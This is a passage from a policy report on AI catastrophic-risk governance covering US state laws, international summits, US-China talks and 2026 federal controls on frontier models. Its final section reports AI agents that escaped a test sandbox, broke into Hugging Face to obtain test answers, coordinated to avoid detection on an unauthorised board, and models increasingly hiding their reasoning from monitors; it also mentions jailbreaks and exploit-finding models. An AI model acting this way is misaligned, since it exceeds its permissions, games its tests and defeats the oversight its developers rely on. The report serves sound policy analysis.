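Industry's main complaint is that companies will have to follow fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, told the same panel as Fiefia that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes the Illinois law as part of a growing patchwork. But Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework", which seems more accurate for frontier models, because the laws' definitions are nearly identical and small businesses do not train such models. The complaint is stronger for the many state laws on hiring, chatbots and deepfakes. Industry is also divided, as OpenAI has endorsed some state bills.

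Supporters of state laws argue that states can act when the federal government will not. Trump ended the federal reporting duty in January 2025, and California had a law with some of the same aims by September. State requirements have since become stricter in some respects, first with faster reporting and then with audits. State laws also give Congress a standard to match. The Obernolte–Trahan draft used the same revenue threshold as SB 53 and a very similar definition of catastrophic risk. In Illinois, a company can comply by following a federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires equivalent audits.

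These laws can become entrenched too. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warns that the longer Congress waits to preempt state laws, the harder it will be, because companies will have built compliance teams and states will have officials whose work depends on the laws.

New York is the best evidence that state laws can also lower ambitions. Its legislature had already voted for a release ban when California adopted SB 53, and Hochul could then ask legislators to copy California's milder text. She might have weakened or vetoed the bill anyway, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047. But Illinois also started from SB 53, and each state that adopts its text makes a release ban look more unusual. This resembles Kingdon's softening, except that the familiar proposal spreads partly because it requires less.

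The state laws therefore seem to have kept a window open for disclosure and audits, while making it less likely that a state will claim the power to stop a model. Dependence on AI does not explain this pattern well, because the largest retreat came in 2024 and 2025, and the rules became somewhat stricter in 2026, when more people used the technology. The bills were not a strong test of whether entrenchment prevents regulation, since none of them would have taken existing products away from most users.

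More states may act soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats took full control of six more states in the midterm elections. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill he withdrew earlier in 2026. Much like SB 53, it would require published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

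## International summits and the United Nations

State and national laws apply only to companies that do business in that state or country, but a dangerous model could come from anywhere. Governments have discussed this problem at international meetings since November 2023. Their joint declarations became milder in Paris and New Delhi. In the autumn of 2026, a partly different group of governments, which did not include the United States or China, asked for much stronger measures. None of these declarations legally requires a government to act on catastrophic risk.

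### Bletchley and Seoul

In September 2023, Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction risk to the UN General Assembly (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, two days after Biden signed his executive order. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They named deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control as sources of risk, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

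The commitments in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration were much weaker than its description of the danger. The signatories promised to study risks of shared concern, support a network of researchers and build "respective risk-based policies", which could differ from country to country. They also wrote that developers had a particularly strong responsibility to make powerful models safe, but they appointed nobody to check. A government could therefore meet its commitments without passing a law, which probably made it easier for rivals to sign the same text.

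At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish their methods for assessing severe risks and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and breaking the promises carried no legal penalty. California's SB 53 later made it a legal duty to publish a similar framework, but it did not require developers to hold back a dangerous model.

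The same month, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first legally binding treaty on AI. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not specifically address extinction.

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty to act on AI risk, even without a treaty. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Under that principle, governments should not postpone protection against serious and irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the principle requires. Even if the argument is right, states would still have to negotiate the details, such as whether to test, license or halt AI models.

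### Paris and New Delhi

France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists the organisers' priorities, which included trusted AI, sharing the benefits widely and giving countries independent access to AI resources. The resulting *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covered only civilian uses. Safety was one of several qualities its signatories wanted AI to have, along with openness, inclusiveness and transparency.

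China and India signed the Paris summit's statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports 58 signatory countries, while tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą* reports 61. The United States and Britain had different motives for refusing, so a missing signature is poor evidence that a government was unconcerned. Vice President JD Vance used his speech to criticise excessive regulation, whereas the British government complained that the statement did not adequately address national security and global governance.

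The statement from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 had more signatories but required even less of them. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports that 86 countries signed it and that it contained no concrete commitment to regulate. The United States signed, although Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, had told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI." Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the American signature showed that the industry approved of the agenda. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, was more positive, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential." He wanted countries to develop them into binding law.

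Governments' language about AI risk had softened by the New Delhi summit. At Bletchley, they had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of potentially catastrophic risks. In New Delhi, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*, they agreed that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". They also endorsed voluntary measures led by industry and a shared library of optional technical tools for making AI trustworthy.

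### Why the agenda moved towards investment

Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and after that any host who wanted an American signature had to avoid anything resembling regulation. Competition also increased. Druzin and colleagues note that strong new Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba challenged the dominance of American companies just before the summit.

The hosts had their own economic aims. France, the home of Mistral, wanted Europe to depend less on foreign technology. India was the first developing country to host a summit, and many of its guests were more worried about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. The New Delhi summit attracted over $250 billion in investment commitments for infrastructure and about $20 billion from venture capital firms. A host seeking investment on this scale has little reason to make catastrophic risk the main subject.

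Inviting more countries probably weakened the text too. Bletchley brought together 28 countries to discuss frontier models, while participants from more than 100 countries came to Paris. India's government delayed the New Delhi statement by a day to collect more signatures. Seeking the widest possible agreement has a similar effect to Kingdon's softening, because the host could lose a signature over any demand that one government dislikes.

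### What African governments have prioritised

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers 35 speeches, press releases and other public statements about AI by ten African governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026. It also covers the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union's continental strategy, and rates each document on how much it emphasised development and how seriously it treated safety.

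All 13 national strategies scored high on development. Nigeria linked AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wanted to be a hub for Africa. On safety, Nigeria and Morocco scored high, while six countries, including Egypt and Senegal, scored low. When governments discussed safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems or to the concentration of power in a few companies and states.

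A simple explanation is that governments short of money for hospitals and electricity give distant risks lower priority. Iluobe and Selvan partly agree, but reply that some harms, such as election disinformation, are already happening, and that technology companies influence which issues governments take up. They add that familiar harms have identifiable victims and fit existing regulations. Loss of control lacks both advantages, in Washington as well as Nairobi.

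The study is limited by its reliance on public documents, which show how governments want to present AI and may differ from what officials believe or do. Its ratings also depend on the researchers' judgement. For instance, Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its public statements scored low.

Even so, the findings matter for the idea that policy windows close as the AI industry becomes entrenched. Iluobe and Selvan cite an estimate that Africa accounts for less than 0.5 percent of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, so its governments can hardly be protecting an industry they already depend on. The hope of future growth alone seems to be enough to push catastrophic risk down the agenda.

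The study also suggests that signing a summit declaration is limited evidence of a government's priorities. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's sentence about catastrophic harm, but the study found little on the subject in their own documents.

### The UN panel and the autumn of 2026

The UN moved more slowly than the summits but created permanent bodies. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory group. Its final report in 2024 recommended a scientific panel, a regular dialogue between governments and a fund for poorer countries, as he described in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*. Member states endorsed the panel and the dialogue that September and formally established them in August 2025. dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) reports that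 the panel's preliminary findings, released on July 1, 2026, included the risk of a "superintelligence" that could become difficult to control. The panel advises governments but cannot impose rules on them.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance also took place in July. According to Guterres, 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in an AI debate before. Their participation makes the process more representative, but many of their governments were new to the subject.

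On September 21, Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Their leaders cited AI systems that had bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computers. They wanted companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities (News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)).

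Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission initially signed the call. By late November, 32 countries had signed, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch, and that the call is not binding and specifies no thresholds. The call also addresses its demand for "mandatory" testing to companies, leaving open which government would make the testing mandatory.

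Matthias Spielkamp, head of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that Europe and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing law, including computer-crime law, and holding developers liable. He has a point, since the European Commission had by then used its new powers only to ask for information. But European law cannot protect people from a model that never enters the European market, and governments could enforce their own laws while negotiating.

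### The Paris Call

President Macron gathered about 50 participants, some by video, on November 9, 2026. Six countries signed the resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026): France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies that also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but neither the United States nor China signed.

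ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. Governments, researchers and developers would create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, especially for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a public repository and improve early warnings of serious incidents. Developers promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

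The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak. It also sets no shared limit on acceptable risk. The Seoul commitments were stronger in that respect because they at least required companies to set their own limits. Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to access markets. If a large market such as the EU adopted that rule, the voluntary text would become close to binding.

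### The request for a framework within a year

On November 23, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). At the closing press conference he announced a more modest request, calling on member states to "begin discussions" (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

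UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global AI safety framework that would not be a treaty. He wanted independent tests of advanced models, cross-border reports of serious incidents, comparable national assessments, and the ability for countries to test AI in their own conditions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Many governments would need help with this. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams, while low-income countries have six.

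Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of promises from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so in Kingdon's terms the proposal will lose its main policy entrepreneur about five weeks after its launch. Someone else will have to take it up, and UN negotiations are slow even with a committed sponsor. Shortly before the summit, governments extended their long-running talks on autonomous weapons until 2028.

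Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted her government to buy AI systems only if it had the right to switch them off. A small country could write this condition into its contracts without waiting for a treaty.

### Did official awareness rise steadily?

| Text | Description of the risk | First signatories | Did the US sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU | Yes |
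| Paris, February 2025 | Safety as one of several aims | 58 or 61 countries, by different counts | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "Potential security aspects" | 86 countries | Yes |
| Norway and Finland's call, September 2026 | "Serious risks to safety and security" | 20 countries and the European Commission | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Loss of control and misuse for weapons or cyberattacks | Six countries and ten companies | No |

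These texts fit a pattern of rise, fall and revival better than one of steady increase, much like the American polls on extinction. The revival is clearer in what governments asked for than in how they described the danger. Norway and Finland's call does not use the word "catastrophic", but its signatories wanted mandatory testing and perhaps a new institution, neither of which the Bletchley signatories had requested.

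The signatories also changed, so the texts do not track the same officials' opinions over time. Only ten of the 28 countries at Bletchley were among the 20 that first signed Norway and Finland's call. France is a better comparison, because Macron hosted both Paris meetings. In February 2025 his government emphasised access and shared benefits, and 21 months later it gathered signatures for a text about loss of control. The two meetings had different purposes, but French priorities seem to have changed.

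Individual leaders may have remained worried while the declarations softened. Guterres spoke of an "existential threat" in January 2024. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017. These counts don't show whether interest dipped between those years or how many of the leaders were worried about catastrophe.

### Talks between the United States and China

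The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have not joined the autumn's joint calls and have instead talked to each other. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

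The channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company. Without a quick explanation, Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government. However, the White House announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

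Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, supported the principle but warned that commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments defined which decisions humans must make.

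Neither the United States nor China has offered to slow down. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and claimed that it led China by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but said it needed careful watching, and he opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That sounds closer to the language of Bletchley, but China did not sign the Paris Call, or Norway and Finland's call when it was launched.

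An incident channel can work even while both countries race to develop AI, because each wants to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. A joint limit on development would require each country to give up something it values and to have a way to check that the other had done the same.

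## Federal controls on AI models in spring and summer 2026

In February 2026 the head of the American delegation told the New Delhi summit that his country rejected global governance of AI. By June, his government was deciding who could use particular American models. That month it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own. Congress passed no law for either purpose. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions by an administration that still opposed AI regulation.

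### What Claude Mythos could do

The immediate worry was hacking. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws unknown to a program's developers) in every major operating system and web browser. To test the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*) put it in a container with no internet access, gave it a program's source code and asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check, usually without further human help.

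One flaw it found, which was 27 years old, would let an attacker remotely crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

AI models' ability to write working attack code had improved quickly. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning. The skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for hacking, so other developers' models would probably gain it too.

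At the time of the announcement, over 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but possibly not in the short run.

### The June order

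Federal officials began drafting a response within weeks. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he did so after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the version Trump signed on June 2 allowed up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

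The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the National Security Agency decide, using classified tests, when a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". Several agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose other early users.

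Only cyber capability counts towards the threshold, so a model that could help design a pathogen or deceive its developers would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. Biden's order had named all of these dangers.

Trump's order cites no specific statute as its basis. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that he could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing system without one. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement. According to Axios, Sacks secured this provision because he feared "regulatory capture", in which the biggest labs shape the rules to suit themselves.

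The administration presented all this as cooperation with industry on cybersecurity. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cites a post in which the White House denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, saw the order as standardising something companies already did, since OpenAI was giving trusted defenders early access to its models. That is a fair reading of the text, but within ten days it was harder to believe that cooperation was optional.

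### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive work. The American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to deny both versions to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that evening.

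Officials gave several reasons. One told Axios that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" the model, or got around its safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. This official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes another official, who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

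Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The claim came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Their report included one example of attack code. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same example, including much weaker ones.

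These results suggest that the material Amazon's researchers extracted was not dangerous in itself. Officials could still have worried that someone would use a similar trick to extract something worse, and they had little time to check. But the same worry applies to every company's models. Anthropic said that no developer could currently rule out jailbreaks, so a consistent policy of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

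On June 26, Lutnick allowed approved American organisations to use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government expanded early access to future models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for official tests. These commitments gave officials much of what the voluntary framework, which did not yet exist, was supposed to provide.

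### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order relied on export control law, which the Commerce Department often uses to keep advanced chips from particular Chinese buyers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that such letters are fairly common but this one's breadth was unprecedented.

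Bloomberg made the letter public on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet restricted foreigners from every country. The law can treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. A more basic difficulty is that someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model's code or weights. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

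The government could reply that access does give away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. It could also argue that certain answers are controlled technology if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face, but he argued that banning all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was in dispute. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January extending export controls to remote access, apparently because it doubted that existing law covered it.

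Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask what evidence he had, what would persuade him to lift the controls and whether other developers would face the same treatment (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had skipped a notice process that the statute requires. A private company sued on June 23, a week before the controls ended.

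### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and science policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, but issued no legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default." After further tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, officials approved a wide release, which OpenAI scheduled for July 9 (Axios).

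The framework was due on August 1, but the administration reportedly finished it a few days late and declined to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, including advanced ones from China. The government therefore has most influence over the companies that already cooperate with it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

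### Does this amount to licensing?

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He argues that no single step created it, but that together the steps let the president determine the standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. After what happened to Anthropic, a company could hardly treat the next request as optional.

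Some on the right also see the federal controls as a form of licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as an involuntary licensing regime in practice. Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, called the government's approach "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

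"De facto licensing" describes the release of GPT-5.6 quite well, because OpenAI waited for approval that it believed it needed. But no law made it illegal to release a model without permission, as a licensing system would. OpenAI could have refused, and Anthropic had already released its models when the government acted. Two interventions in one month are also little evidence of a settled system, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The main difference from the licence that Altman requested in 2023 is that he wanted safety standards set in advance, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to negotiate with officials who had published none.

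### A policy window without a disaster or a public campaign

ChatGPT had alarmed both the public and politicians, but the people who mattered in June 2026 were security officials. Few voters ranked AI among their top issues at the time, and there had been no disaster. The warning shot was a set of test results for Mythos Preview, which its own developer published.

Hacking was also a familiar problem for the agencies involved, which already had staff, secure test facilities and a duty to protect government networks. So they probably acted faster than they would have on loss of control. Like Biden in 2023, they could act without Congress, so no statute resulted.

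The episode also fits Kingdon's point that proposals need to exist before a window opens. No law set out how to restrict a dangerous model, so the Commerce Department used a law meant for exports. As a result, an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans, including people using the models to fix vulnerabilities.

Dependence on AI did not prevent the shutdown, but Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available, so most customers had a substitute. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) nevertheless reports that losing the two models weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. A model that hospitals and banks had built into their systems over a year would be much harder to withdraw.

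### How easily the controls could end or be misused

Trump or a successor could drop the framework as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order, and the public might not notice because the framework is secret. The controls could also return quickly. When Lutnick first eased them, he reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

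Conner worries more about abuse and gives hypothetical examples. A president could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other, or delay one company's release while a competitor went ahead. Officials could also secretly demand changes to a model's political content. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. However, the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company in a separate dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. Published criteria would have made it easier to tell a security decision from retaliation.

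A statute could supply such criteria. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. The Atlantic Council article proposes that the Commerce Department restrict a model only after the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has examined it and issued a written finding. To suspend a widely used model, the government would have to show broad, ongoing harm and inform Congress within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence.

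These limits would make abuse harder, but requiring ongoing harm is a poor fit for catastrophic risk, because the government would need to act before the harm began. Evidence of a dangerous capability would be a better trigger, though it would give officials more discretion. Either trigger could also discourage companies from voluntarily sharing test results that might lead to a ban. To avoid this, the proposal recommends review thresholds that do not depend on what companies volunteer, which would probably require mandatory testing.

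## Rogue AI agents, industry warnings and Congress in late 2026

In June 2026, federal officials worried that people would use AI models for hacking. In July, OpenAI's models broke into a company that nobody had asked them to attack. By mid-September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreed that AI development should slow down, but Congress passed no AI safety law before the November midterm elections. The main federal response was a voluntary accord that President Trump signed with six companies.

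### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and code. In July its security team detected and contained an intrusion. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking ability in an environment without direct internet access, with some of their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face to obtain answers to the test. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* places the attack in August, but OpenAI's announcement came before then.

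The attack was much larger than people first thought. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

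In September, Senator Blumenthal (2026), who had chaired the 2023 hearing with Altman, made more allegations in a letter to him. Blumenthal said the agents had worked together to avoid detection. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 of the agents' posts on an abandoned German website and suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June. Blumenthal also cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had let outside auditors see data from only one week of the operation.

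The attack was sudden and did identifiable harm, so it fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than ChatGPT's release did. The public also learned of it at about the same time as politicians, but this was partly luck. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, only OpenAI might have known. According to Blumenthal's letter, one OpenAI employee said that the attack looked like "a big warning shot" to outsiders, but that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

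The attack is fairly strong evidence about loss of control, because for days the models did something OpenAI had not intended. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, since OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards and they were pursuing the narrow goal of a good test result. However, it was not an isolated event. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic has reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

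### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI already had a policy for models with dangerous hacking abilities. Under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, it would "halt further development" of a model that reached the "critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought the models had probably reached this level. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it agreed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the policy supported the experts but conceded that its wording left room for dispute.

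On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. According to The Rundown AI, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It has since run its frontier training without live internet access.

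These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a while without a law requiring it to. But OpenAI decided when each pause began and ended, and it released a model, GPT-6 Astra, between the two pauses. Blumenthal complained that, by OpenAI's own account, Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, so OpenAI's restraint depends partly on how careful its competitors are.

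### The calls to slow down

AI companies had begun calling for restraint before the attack. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that in June OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. Anthropic had made a similar statement a week earlier. In late July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help pace automated AI development. Fortune (2026) notes that they wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not yet ask any company to slow down.

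OpenAI's chief scientist went further on September 6. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called for "extreme caution" and wrote that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, partly because monitoring was getting harder. OpenAI's models write out their reasoning as they work, and staff and automated monitors can read it for signs of trouble. The company tries not to train the models on that text, so that they have no direct incentive to hide harmful plans.

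Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AI systems, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

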